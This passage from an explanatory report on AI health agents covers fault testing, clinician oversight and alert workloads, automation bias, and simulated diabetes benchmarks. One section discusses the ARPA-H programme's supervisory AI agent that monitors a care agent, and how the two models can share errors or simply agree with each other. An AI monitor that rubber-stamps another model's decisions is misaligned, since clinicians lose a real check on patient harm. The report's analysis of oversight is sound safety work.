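| Connect many more patients than the clinic expects | Every patient still gets a decision or a fallback |

The time-zone test matters because of a fault in MiWaves. When a participant travelled and missed a self-report, the main controller returned no data for that decision, and the algorithm then had the wrong time of day for all of that person's later decisions. The last test would have exposed the Oralytics request limit, which caused trouble only once enough people had joined.

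Faults can also occur together. A phone with a flat battery may cut off the readings, the model and the patient's messages at once. The eight triggers make 28 pairs, and testing each pair with glucose falling, steady and rising takes 84 runs, which a simulator could finish overnight. Each run should continue until the system has returned to normal, because errors such as the duplicate correction after a pen dose appear only then.

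In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to verify that users can do what a fallback requires of them, and suggests that training include practice with failures. A simulator can't show how people will respond, so a team could set off test alarms at night and measure how long volunteers take to wake up and do a finger-prick test. If most take 6 minutes but one in ten takes 40, a 15-minute timer will be too slow for that tenth, and the software may have to call a relative sooner.

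The team should also run the rules on months of recorded data to see how often they would take effect without good reason. Suppose each patient loses readings for more than 20 minutes twice a week. A clinic with 300 patients would have 600 periods at the preset rate every week. If 2% of those periods ended in a call for help, someone would need to answer 12 calls a week, many of them at night.

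## Arranging human oversight and escalation

When the agent escalates a case at night, the patient is protected only if someone with the authority to act responds. The clinic therefore has to decide which of the agent's decisions a person will see, and when.

### Approval, alerts and review afterwards

A clinician can approve an action before the agent carries it out, step in when software raises an alert, or review past decisions in the log. The table compares these arrangements for a clinic with 10,000 patients, assuming a clinician spends five minutes on each case.

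| Arrangement | What it can stop | How fast it works | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | A wrong action that the agent proposes | Before any harm, but treatment waits for the clinician | 28 hours if each patient has one dose change a month; 833 hours if every patient has one decision a day |
| Intervention on alerts | Harm that has begun or is about to begin, if the software detects it | Minutes to hours | 42 hours at the alert rate worked out below |
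| Review afterwards | Repetition of an error | Days to weeks | 8 hours for 1% of daily decisions |

Having a nurse approve each of the agent's proposals can't catch an omission, because the nurse sees only what the agent proposes. It also doesn't work for treatments that change quickly. An insulin pump that receives a glucose reading every five minutes could change its dose 288 times a day, so the clinic can only approve the pump's limits in advance.

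Alerts can reveal an omission if fixed code raises them from the patient's readings, but not if the agent decides when to raise them.

Reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards is usually too late to help the patient concerned, but it can protect later patients. Most decisions in a random sample will be sound, so the clinic should also read the agent's decisions from the two weeks before each emergency admission. This will reveal failures to act as well as wrong actions.

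Most clinics will need a mixture of oversight methods. For the heart failure patient, a nurse could approve each change to her furosemide, fixed code could raise an alert when she gains weight quickly, and a doctor could review the log after any hospital admission.

### How many alerts a clinic can answer

Suppose that on any given day one patient in 1,000 has an event that needs a clinician, such as fluid building up in the lungs. The alert software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects 90% of these events. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it stays silent on 95% of the days when a patient has no event. For 10,000 patients, each day brings:

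true alerts = 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 10,000 × 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

review time = 509 × 5 minutes ≈ 42 hours

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. If seven nurses each spend six hours a day on them, each handles about 73 alerts a day, roughly one of them real. A nurse who has dismissed 50 in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

The false alerts are so numerous because 9,990 of the 10,000 patients have no event that day. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would find about one more event a day and leave the 500 false alerts in place. Raising the specificity has a much larger effect on the workload:

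| Specificity | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 42 hours |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 9 hours |
| 99.9% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

The table holds sensitivity at 90%, but a stricter threshold usually lowers it. If raising specificity from 95% to 99% cut sensitivity to 70%, the clinic would save about 33 hours of review a day but miss three events a day instead of one, or 730 more a year.

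A second check can remove many false alerts with smaller drawbacks. The software could ask each patient who triggers an alert to repeat the measurement and answer a question about breathlessness. If this check also has 90% sensitivity, and its specificity is 90%, it leaves about 8 true alerts and 50 false ones, which take under five hours to review. The clinic then misses about two events a day. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Patients who don't answer should stay on the nurse's list, since some will be too ill to reply.

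The figures are also based on one check per patient per day. Software that checks every hour has 24 chances a day to raise a false alert, so each check needs a specificity of about 99.8% to keep the daily specificity at 95%.

Thresholds must also suit the measurement. SAGE, the sleep agent by Lee and colleagues, sends a notification when a value differs by more than 30% from its seven-day average. They chose this rule to avoid tiring users with alerts, but left the notifications out of their evaluation, so the rule's false-alert rate is unknown. The rule would be useless for body weight, because the heart failure patient would have to gain 23 kg to trigger it.

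Alerts also arrive unevenly. If half of the day's 509 alerts come in around eight in the morning, after patients have weighed themselves, seven nurses will need three hours to work through them. The software should therefore sort the queue by how soon each patient could come to harm.

### Writing the escalation message

A nurse with five minutes for an alert needs to see quickly why it went off. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten outpatient physicians about what they would need to oversee an AI that questions patients. The physicians preferred the SOAP note, a standard format that covers what the patient reports (subjective), what others have measured (objective), what it probably means (assessment) and what to do (plan). They also wanted to be able to edit the note and read the original conversation.

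A health agent's message also needs a reply deadline and a default action if no one meets it, because the patient's condition can change in the meantime. A message about the heart failure patient's weight gain might read as follows.

| Part | Message to the heart failure nurse, Tuesday 09:10 |
|---|---|
| Reason | Possible fluid retention; she reports waking up breathless last night |
| Trend | Weight 78.9 kg, up 1.6 kg since Saturday; resting pulse 82, up from 74; about half her usual steps; blood pressure 108/66 |
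| Data quality | Sunday's weight is missing; software rejected Monday's 91 kg; last kidney blood test was three months ago |
| Proposed action | One extra 40 mg furosemide tablet today and a kidney blood test this week |
| Reason for doubt | Her blood pressure is low, so the extra tablet could make her faint |
| Already done | The system has sent her the list of emergency signs and the number to call |
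| Deadline | 12:30 today |
| Without a reply | Her dose stays the same, and the system calls the duty doctor at 12:30 |

The clinic can work out the deadline backwards from the treatment time. Suppose it wants her to take any extra tablet by 14:00, so that she isn't getting up in the night to go to the toilet. If the duty doctor needs an hour to review the case and half an hour to reach her, the nurse has until 12:30.

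If nobody replies to an approval request, the agent's default action has to be safe for that particular patient, and it should never be the action that needs approval. Otherwise the agent could raise a dose without approval just because the reviewer was busy. Doing nothing further is also unsafe because the patient may be getting worse, so the software has to contact a second person.

Only a recorded decision should stop the escalation timer, because a nurse may open the message and then get called away before deciding. If new readings arrive in the meantime, the software should update the message and cancel any approval that relied on the old ones. For example, a blood pressure of 92/58 at 11:00 would be a good reason to reconsider the extra tablet.

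### Whether clinicians catch a model's errors

Even a clear message may not help if the nurse tends to accept whatever the agent proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

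| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered the reasoning score only in those three, the drop there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the model. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

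Radiologists were even more easily misled in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A nurse might come to trust a health agent even more, because it could give hundreds of good proposals before a bad one, but the study did not test this.

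Doctors also accept wrong readings from ordinary medical software. The review *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. A tenth of the cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An agent that passes on a watch's rhythm label could cause the same mistake.

The escalation message should give the nurse the readings themselves, so that checking the agent's output takes seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, so asking the agent to explain itself isn't a reliable remedy.

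Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2025 trial of real care in Kenya, found no significant difference in treatment failure between patients whose clinicians had a model's help (2.2%) and those whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

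A clinic can test how well its reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding a wrong proposal to their queue, such as a furosemide increase for a dehydrated patient. The software must block any of these proposals that a nurse approves. If the nurses reject only 60% of them, the clinic should assume that they also approve four in ten of the agent's own bad doses. It could then try hiding the agent's proposal until the nurse has recorded a judgement, which would take longer but keep the proposal from influencing the nurse.

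### Google's test of approval before advice

Vedadi and colleagues tested an approval process in simulated primary care with AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. It questioned patients by text but had instructions not to give them a diagnosis or treatment plan. It then wrote a SOAP note and a draft message with its advice. A physician could edit both, and either send the message or arrange a follow-up.

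Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. A group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same task as AMIE under the same restrictions. The 20 overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know whether a person or AMIE had interviewed the patient.

AMIE did better than both groups on most measures. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Overseers sent its message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios.

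The oversight itself went less well. Independent physicians judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's scenarios, although this was better than for either human group. The usual problem was that overseers edited the notes poorly. Their edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 scenarios and lowered it in 13. Overseers also had only the information AMIE had collected, and AMIE had asked about just 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important.

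Reviewing a case for approval still took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. Most health-agent alerts involve less reading than a new diagnosis, but a clinic that allows five minutes per alert should time real reviews before it hires staff.

The researchers did not plant errors, so the test doesn't measure how often physicians catch them. They acknowledge that the set-up differs from real practice and probably underestimates the clinicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later reported this kind of research in a working primary care clinic.

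### Patients as the last check

When the agent writes to patients directly, they are often the only people who can catch a mistake before it causes harm. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well people in the UK use a chatbot's medical advice, though the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024.

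The 1,298 participants each imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. They listed the conditions they might have and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

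Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. Users did little to filter out bad suggestions, since 39% of the conditions they finally listed were correct, compared with 34% of those the models suggested. In one case, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

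Sensors would solve part of this problem, because a patient doesn't have to remember to report a weight gain when the scale has already sent the reading. The agent still relies on the patient to report breathlessness and missed tablets, so it should ask about them directly, and then ask what the patient is going to do. If the heart failure patient replies "rest and see how I feel tomorrow" after the agent has told her to call the nurse today, the software can alert the nurse.

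Some newer evidence suggests that structured questions help. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 US adults who used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Every version of the chatbot gave safe and appropriate information, and the versions that followed a set sequence of steps were more useful than a loosely instructed one. However, the participants were already preparing to see a clinician, so the study doesn't show whether such a chatbot would help people recognise an emergency.

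### ADVOCATE's plan for a supervisory agent

Neither clinicians nor patients catch errors reliably, and 42 hours of alerts a day is more than most clinics can handle, so some developers want a second AI, called a supervisory agent, to do much of the checking of the first one's decisions. The largest public effort to build one for health agents is ADVOCATE, run by the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H).

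ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), a call for proposals issued in January, describes a care agent that would provide round-the-clock care to patients with heart failure or a past heart attack, using their medical records and wearable data. It could change prescriptions without a clinician's approval. A supervisory agent would monitor the patient's messages and the care agent's output, and judge the risk of acting and of not acting. It would then let a decision proceed, send it to a clinician, or stop the care agent and put it into a safe mode. ARPA-H wants to end the practice of clinicians approving each output first, but asks health systems to keep that step for high-risk situations.

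ARPA-H chose the teams in September 2026. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme.

| Team | What it plans to build or do |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | A care agent in which a language model talks to patients and a rules engine makes the clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | A care agent based on its patient app, Olivia, which monitors continuously and analyses more deeply when a patient's health changes |
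| UpDoc | A care agent in which rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols |
| Stanford University | The supervisory agent |
| Duke University and Kaiser Permanente | Trials of the agents in their own and partner health systems |

*Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that Atman's engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. Atman and UpDoc thus both keep the final treatment decision away from the language model, even though the programme's purpose is autonomy. A supervisory agent in such systems would mainly have to catch facts that the model had misread.

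Stanford's system would work in three stages, each using more computing power than the last. It would filter for unusual cases, screen them against rules, and use a research agent to audit claims and give a reason for each verdict. This order saves money, but if the research agent receives only cases flagged by the first two stages, it will never fully audit an error that looks ordinary and breaks no rule.

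The call for proposals sets targets for the first and second years.

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Care agent: serious errors | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Care agent: appropriate triage | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisory agent: judging whether the care agent is accurate | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisory agent: judging urgency and the risk of an intervention | Above 90% | Above 97% |
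| Supervisory agent: response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

The 95% target for judging accuracy could be misleading. If the care agent makes a serious error in 3% of decisions, a supervisory agent that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to know both the share of serious errors it catches and the share of sound decisions it approves. Suppose both are 95% and the care agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, 300 of them seriously wrong. The supervisory agent would catch 285 errors, miss 15, and flag 485 sound decisions. Clinicians would then have 770 cases to review, which would take about 64 hours a day at five minutes each.

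All of this is still a plan. In early December 2026, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page listed the programme's aims and teams but no results. The care-agent teams must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their award, around September 2028. Atman plans to run its system in shadow mode at one centre before then. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently.

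### Whether the second model repeats the first one's mistakes

The main argument for a supervisory agent is that it can read every decision within seconds at any hour, whereas a clinic's staff might read 1% of them a day later. It also doesn't get tired after 50 false alerts, and unlike a dose limit, it can look for needed interventions that weren't made.

The main worry is that the care agent and the supervisory agent may make the same mistake. Suppose the care agent makes 100 serious errors, and the supervisory agent normally misses 10% of such errors. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, 10 errors get through. But if both misunderstand the same 50 cases, the supervisory agent misses all 50 and 10% of the rest, so 55 get through. For example, a supervisory agent built on the same model as ChatGPT Health might well have approved its advice in the asthma case.

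ARPA-H wants the two agents trained differently, partly to avoid "AI sycophancy", in which one model simply agrees with the other. Even teams that build both kinds of agent must keep them technically independent. But other parts of the plan make shared errors more likely. Teams must build both agents on existing foundation models (large general-purpose models), and only a few companies make the strongest ones. UpDoc (2026) has announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA are joining its effort, so both agents might well use an OpenAI model. The agents will also learn from records at the same health systems. If those systems have tended to undertreat some patients, both agents could learn undertreatment as the norm.

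Results for AI checkers so far are mixed. In the radiology simulation by Eminovic and colleagues, adding a second language model reduced serious errors only modestly. AMIE also had a second agent, which checked every reply for medical advice and could rewrite it up to three times. Raters still found such advice in 6 of the 60 interviews. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had no such checker, gave such advice about as often. Neither study measured how many of the missed errors the two models shared.

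A builder can make shared errors less likely by using models from different companies and by giving the supervisory agent the original readings instead of the care agent's summary. The supervisory agent should also reach its own assessment before it sees the care agent's explanation. These measures don't help if the data are wrong, because a scale that has drifted by 1.6 kg will give both models the same wrong weight. Human oversight isn't automatically independent either, because a nurse who sees only the care agent's message can be misled by its errors.

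The most useful test of a supervisory agent uses the care agent's real mistakes. Suppose clinicians have confirmed 60 serious errors in the care agent's log. The builder gives the supervisory agent those cases, mixed with sound decisions and without the clinicians' verdicts, and it approves 24 of the 60 errors. Its miss rate on real errors is 40%, even if it missed only 10% of the artificial errors its developers wrote to test it. The clinic should use the 40% figure when it decides which decisions no longer need a nurse's approval.

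## Testing the agent in simulation and against expert judgement

Until the agent has run on real patients' data, its builder has no log of real mistakes to test with. The builder can still ask the agent questions with known answers, have experts rate its decisions, or connect it to a simulated patient whose body responds to its actions.

### What each test can show

An exam question about the heart failure patient might ask which blood test should follow an increase in furosemide. A computer can mark thousands of such answers, but the question's writer has already selected the relevant facts, so the agent doesn't have to find them. For an expert rating, a nurse reads Tuesday's weight, pulse and blood pressure and judges the agent's proposal to give an extra tablet. The nurse may notice a fault that no answer key covers, but can only predict what the tablet would do. In a simulation, a mathematical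 model of the body calculates how the tablet affects Wednesday's weight.

Recordings of past patients can't replace a simulated patient. If a recorded patient took one tablet and the agent proposes two, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after two.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the agent knows facts and can reason from the ones it receives | Whether it would look for the right facts, and what its decisions lead to |
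| Expert rating | Whether a decision looks sound to a qualified person | Whether the patient would follow the advice and benefit |
| Simulated patient | How decisions add up when each one changes the next reading | Anything about the body or the patient's behaviour that the simulator leaves out |

### Google's personal health agent

Question sets and expert ratings can give very different impressions of the same system. Xu and Heydari ran ten evaluations of Google's prototype, which took more than 1,100 hours of human work. The prototype ran on Gemini 2.0, now an old model family.

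The sub-agent that looks up medical knowledge scored 83.6% on 2,145 multiple-choice questions in endocrinology, cardiology, sleep medicine and fitness. The same Gemini model without the sub-agent's tools scored 81.8%. Five physicians also compared health summaries that the two systems had written for 30 people from wearable data, laboratory results and questionnaires. They rated 96.4% of the sub-agent's summaries as comprehensive, compared with 64.2% of the plain model's. The benefit of the tools was therefore much clearer in these ratings than in the exam scores. Even so, the physicians rated a fifth of the sub-agent's summaries "not useful".

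Data scientists wrote 173 checks for the data-analysis sub-agent's code. The code passed 75.5% of them at the first attempt and 79.0% after up to five attempts. The sub-agent's advice could therefore sound reasonable but depend on a wrong calculation that a reader might never notice.

The team tested the whole system with 50 characters created from the data of real volunteers. About 1,200 volunteers had shared Fitbit records, blood tests and a questionnaire. A Gemini model played each character in conversations with the full agent and with two simpler designs. One used a single agent for everything, and the other used a program to merge separate replies from the three sub-agents. Five health coaches and twenty people who used wearables read all 150 conversations without knowing which system had produced them.

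| Ranked best | Full agent | Merged replies | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wearable users, overall preference | 48.7% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| By health coaches, response quality | 80.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |

The users saw little difference between the two simpler designs, but the coaches ranked the single agent last in two-thirds of comparisons. Xu and Heydari suggest that users value one coherent account, while experts notice a lack of depth. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for expert review.

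The coaches specialised in fitness, nutrition and sport, so their approval is little evidence that the agent can handle drug doses or triage. Each simulated user was a language model given a background story and goals, which may have made the task easier than it would be with real patients. No real person followed the advice, and Xu and Heydari acknowledge that they haven't studied whether the agent changes users' behaviour over time.

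### Ratings of when to intervene

A health agent must also decide whether to intervene at all. *The Last JITAI?* (2024) reports an early comparison of a language model with people on this task, dating from June 2023. Haag, Kumar and colleagues invented three patients in cardiac rehabilitation and put each in five situations. In one, a woman has been knitting in front of the television for two hours. GPT-4, in ten separate chats, ten health professionals and ten laypeople decided whether to send a prompt encouraging physical activity and, if so, wrote it. This produced 450 responses. Other professionals and laypeople rated how appropriate each response was, on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing its source.

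| Source of the response | Average rating by 27 laypeople | Average rating by 11 professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.47 | 5.44 |
| Health professionals | 4.60 | 4.57 |
| Laypeople | 4.47 | 4.69 |

Both groups of raters rated GPT-4's responses highest. But neither group rated the professionals' responses significantly differently from the laypeople's, which casts doubt on whether the ratings measured clinical judgement. Haag and colleagues point out that professionals don't normally write phone prompts. Each rating also covered the decision and the message together, so friendly wording could compensate for a prompt that GPT-4 should not have sent. For example, GPT-4 suggested a light walk to a patient recovering from a cold, and one professional would rather have let the patient rest.

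In their comments, the professionals noted possible harm from GPT-4's responses in 3% of cases and from their colleagues' responses in 11%. Comments were optional, so these figures aren't error rates. The professionals gave GPT-4's responses an average rating of 4.44 when they knew the source and 5.61 when they didn't. The sample was small and the difference could be due to chance, but a clinic that asks its nurses to rate an agent should still hide which proposals are the agent's.

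No patient received any of these prompts. The raters also scored "effectiveness", but they were predicting it, whereas HeartSteps measured it by counting steps.

Newer studies use stronger models, but an independent standard for judging their advice is still hard to find. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write sleep advice from the Fitbit records of 1,500 people. They then trained models small enough to run on a user's own device to imitate that advice. The smallest beat GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT Health and the medical system OpenEvidence on every automated measure. However, the training answers and the answers for the 300 test cases came from the same process, so the small models had an advantage on any measure that compared their advice with those answers.

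Medical students gave the smallest model's advice an average of 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. The raters weren't independent, because the research team supplied them. The safety average is also too close to the maximum to distinguish a good system from a better one, and most sleep advice has little potential for harm anyway.

A simulator can supply the correct answers instead. Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi (2026), in *Affective Agent*, trained small models to decide whether to adjust a room's lighting or temperature for a stressed person, wait, or abstain. The simulator determined the correct answer from facts hidden from the model. Two versions were right in 78% and 81% of 1,600 decisions, compared with 48% for a controller with fixed rules. The same simulator had produced the training examples, so these scores show that the models learned its logic. Mun and colleagues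 leave it to future studies to find out whether real people would benefit.

The models' stated confidence also differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 26 to 30 percentage points. A model with an error of that size might be right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. The system abstains when the model's stated confidence is low, but this doesn't prevent confident errors, so the team also limits what the system can do.

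### DiabAgent and its simulated patients

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored its agent on the simulated patient's glucose, so it didn't need an answer key. The agent, presented in November 2026, treats people with type 1 diabetes. Once an hour, the language model receives the recent glucose readings, the pump's records and an estimate of insulin on board. It then takes one of six actions: give insulin, change the background rate, order a finger-prick test, give fast-acting carbohydrate, replace the infusion set (the tube and needle that carry insulin under the skin), or wait. It also chooses which events should wake it early, up to six times a day, and keeps notes on how the patient responds.

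The simulator, DiabetSim, calculates how glucose changes with insulin, meals, exercise and illness. It varies the patient's insulin sensitivity from day to day. It can also simulate device failures, such as a drifting sensor or a leaking infusion site. The agent receives only the device readings, but its score is based on the patient's true glucose.

The benchmark, SweetBench, contains 212 tasks of 72 hours each. They come from 32 scenarios about meals, leftover insulin, exercise, changing insulin needs, pump faults, sensor errors and illness. Each scenario involves four to eight simulated patients. In the main test, nobody tells the agent about meals or other events. The score runs from 0 to 100:

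score = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × low-glucose score + 0.15 × steadiness score

Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose is between 72 and 144 mg/dL, a narrower range than the 70 to 180 used to test LLM-T1D. The low-glucose score is 100 if glucose never drops below 70 mg/dL and falls to zero if glucose is below that level 15% of the time. The steadiness score is 100 if the standard deviation of glucose is 18 mg/dL or less and falls to zero at 108 or more.

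The team compared five models with OpenAPS, open-source software that automates insulin pumps, and with two versions of a standard dose calculator.

| Controller | Decides every | Score | Time in range | Low-glucose score | Steadiness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 minutes | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 minutes | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 minutes | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
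| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 minutes | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 minutes | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 minutes | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 79.2 |
| Calculator with added rules | 15 minutes | 63.6 | 38.4 | 95.0 | 74.2 |
| Calculator | 15 minutes | 61.2 | 33.8 | 94.5 | 74.4 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS, so a clinic can't assume that the same design will work as well with a cheaper model. Claude led by 2.35 points, of which about 1.5 came from time in range, 0.6 from steadier glucose and 0.3 from fewer lows. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for the lead.

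Both sides had advantages in the comparison. Claude decided once an hour, and OpenAPS scored only 63.2 at that interval. But OpenAPS gained 2.8 points when the team shortened its interval from 30 minutes to 15, and a conventional controller can respond to every five-minute reading. Another gain of that size would have put it level with Claude. Claude's instructions also stated the aim of the score, whereas OpenAPS follows its usual dosing logic. And Claude could order finger-prick tests and carbohydrate, which OpenAPS users would often decide on themselves. The calculators had the largest handicap, because they can't dose for a meal without information about it.

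### What raised and lowered the score

Li and colleagues also changed one part of the set-up at a time, using Claude Opus 5.5. The effects were often larger than the model's lead over OpenAPS, but each was measured in very few runs.

| Change | Score before and after | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep notes from one day to the next | 71.1 → 74.4 | Six set-ups over seven days, one run each |
| Also review each day and plan the next | 74.4 → 78.7 | The same six set-ups, one run each |
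| Add meal details and free-text reports | Leaking site: 55.2 → 98.4; exercise: 82.1 → 97.9 | One run for each figure |
| Decide every 15 minutes instead of every 120 | Leaking site: 51.6 → 62.1; exercise: 81.6 → 85.3 | One run for each figure |
| Run a background controller under the agent | 80.6 → 85.2; 80.2 → 82.8; 74.7 → 74.5 | Three patients, one run for each figure |

**Memory.** On the first day, all versions scored between 72.6 and 74.3. By the seventh, the agent scored 73.9 when its notes were wiped every night and 85.6 when it kept them and reviewed each day. The improvement came mainly from time in range. Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL in any of these runs, so they don't show whether memory helps prevent lows. Feedback on how well the agent had followed its plans added only 0.3 points.

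For the leaking site, giving the agent meal times and amounts raised the score from 55.2 to 60.1, and giving it free text raised the score to 98.4. If the text mentioned the leak, this run tested whether the agent could act on a diagnosis, which is easier than making one. The result is still a good reason to let the agent ask questions, because a patient who answers "the tape is wet" may provide more useful information than another ten glucose readings.

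Deciding every 15 minutes used about four times as much input text as deciding hourly and brought smaller gains than context did. Single runs can also be erratic. With full information about the leaking site, the agent scored 97.8 when it decided every 15 minutes and 99.7 when it decided every two hours. Checking less often is unlikely to have helped, so differences of two or three points may well be due to chance.

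The background controller adjusted the background insulin whenever a new reading arrived, while the agent made less frequent decisions about larger doses, food and equipment. The combination beat the controller alone by 13.4, 3.6 and 6.8 points in the three cases. This division of work suits a treatment that needs both quick corrections and an understanding of the patient's day. However, a temporary rate set by the agent overrides the controller until the rate expires or the agent cancels it, so the controller is not a safety layer.

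### A low that the sensor hid

Averages don't show how the agent got its results, so Li and colleagues describe three episodes in detail. They chose the episodes as illustrations, so the selection doesn't show how often similar episodes occur.

In scenario F06, a nine-year-old girl receives insulin to cover breakfast, misses the meal and then exercises. Her glucose falls, but her sensor reads too high. Ten hours into the run, the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL, which looks safe. Claude checked with a blood glucose meter, which read 50 mg/dL. Five minutes later, Claude gave her 12 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate, then checked again.

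The next morning, the sensor showed about 91. Claude recalled the earlier error and ordered another meter test, which showed 51. Claude then gave her 15 grams of carbohydrate, and 15 minutes later her glucose had risen to 86. On the third morning, it cut her background insulin to 20% for two hours before the expected fall.

With the agent, her glucose was still below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of the three days (two and a half hours), compared with 11% (nearly eight hours) under OpenAPS. The agent scored 72.75 and OpenAPS 48.52.

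The meter test is a safeguard like checking a watch's pulse reading against a blood pressure cuff's. A builder could also require the test in fixed code, for instance whenever a child has had insulin for a meal and nobody has confirmed that she ate. But the agent treated the sensor as suspect without such a rule, and it recalled the fault the next day.

### A leak that came back

The same model did much worse in scenario E04. An adolescent girl's infusion site starts to leak within the first hour, so only 15% of the insulin reaches her body. At times her sensor also reads too high. Claude used meter tests to detect the sensor error, but it repeatedly blamed unreported food or changing insulin needs for her weak response to insulin. It replaced the infusion set after 13 hours, and delivery returned to normal.

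The leak came back at about 24 hours and at about 48, but Claude never replaced the set again. At 50 hours, with the sensor at the top of its display range, Claude gave another 2.5 units. Over the three days it requested 60 doses. The pump delivered 59 and rejected one because it came too soon after the previous dose.

She spent 10.65% of the time in range, but her glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL. Her steadiness score was 47.00, so the overall score was:

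0.50 × 10.65 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 47.00 = 5.33 + 35.00 + 7.05 ≈ 47.4

About three-quarters of the points came from avoiding lows, which was easy while most of the insulin was leaking away. OpenAPS also avoided lows and kept her in range 44.56% of the time, scoring 66.20.

A cap on insulin on board would not have solved the problem, because the pump's record would count insulin that had leaked out, and the cap might block further doses while her body had too little. A better rule would check whether correction doses are working. If two in a row fail to lower glucose by a reasonable fraction of the predicted amount, fixed code could stop further corrections through the pump, tell the patient to change the infusion set, and alert someone. The clinic would also need a plan for giving insulin by pen in the meantime. In a real patient, doses chosen to overcome a leak could cause a severe low if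 the site began to absorb insulin normally again.

### What the average hides

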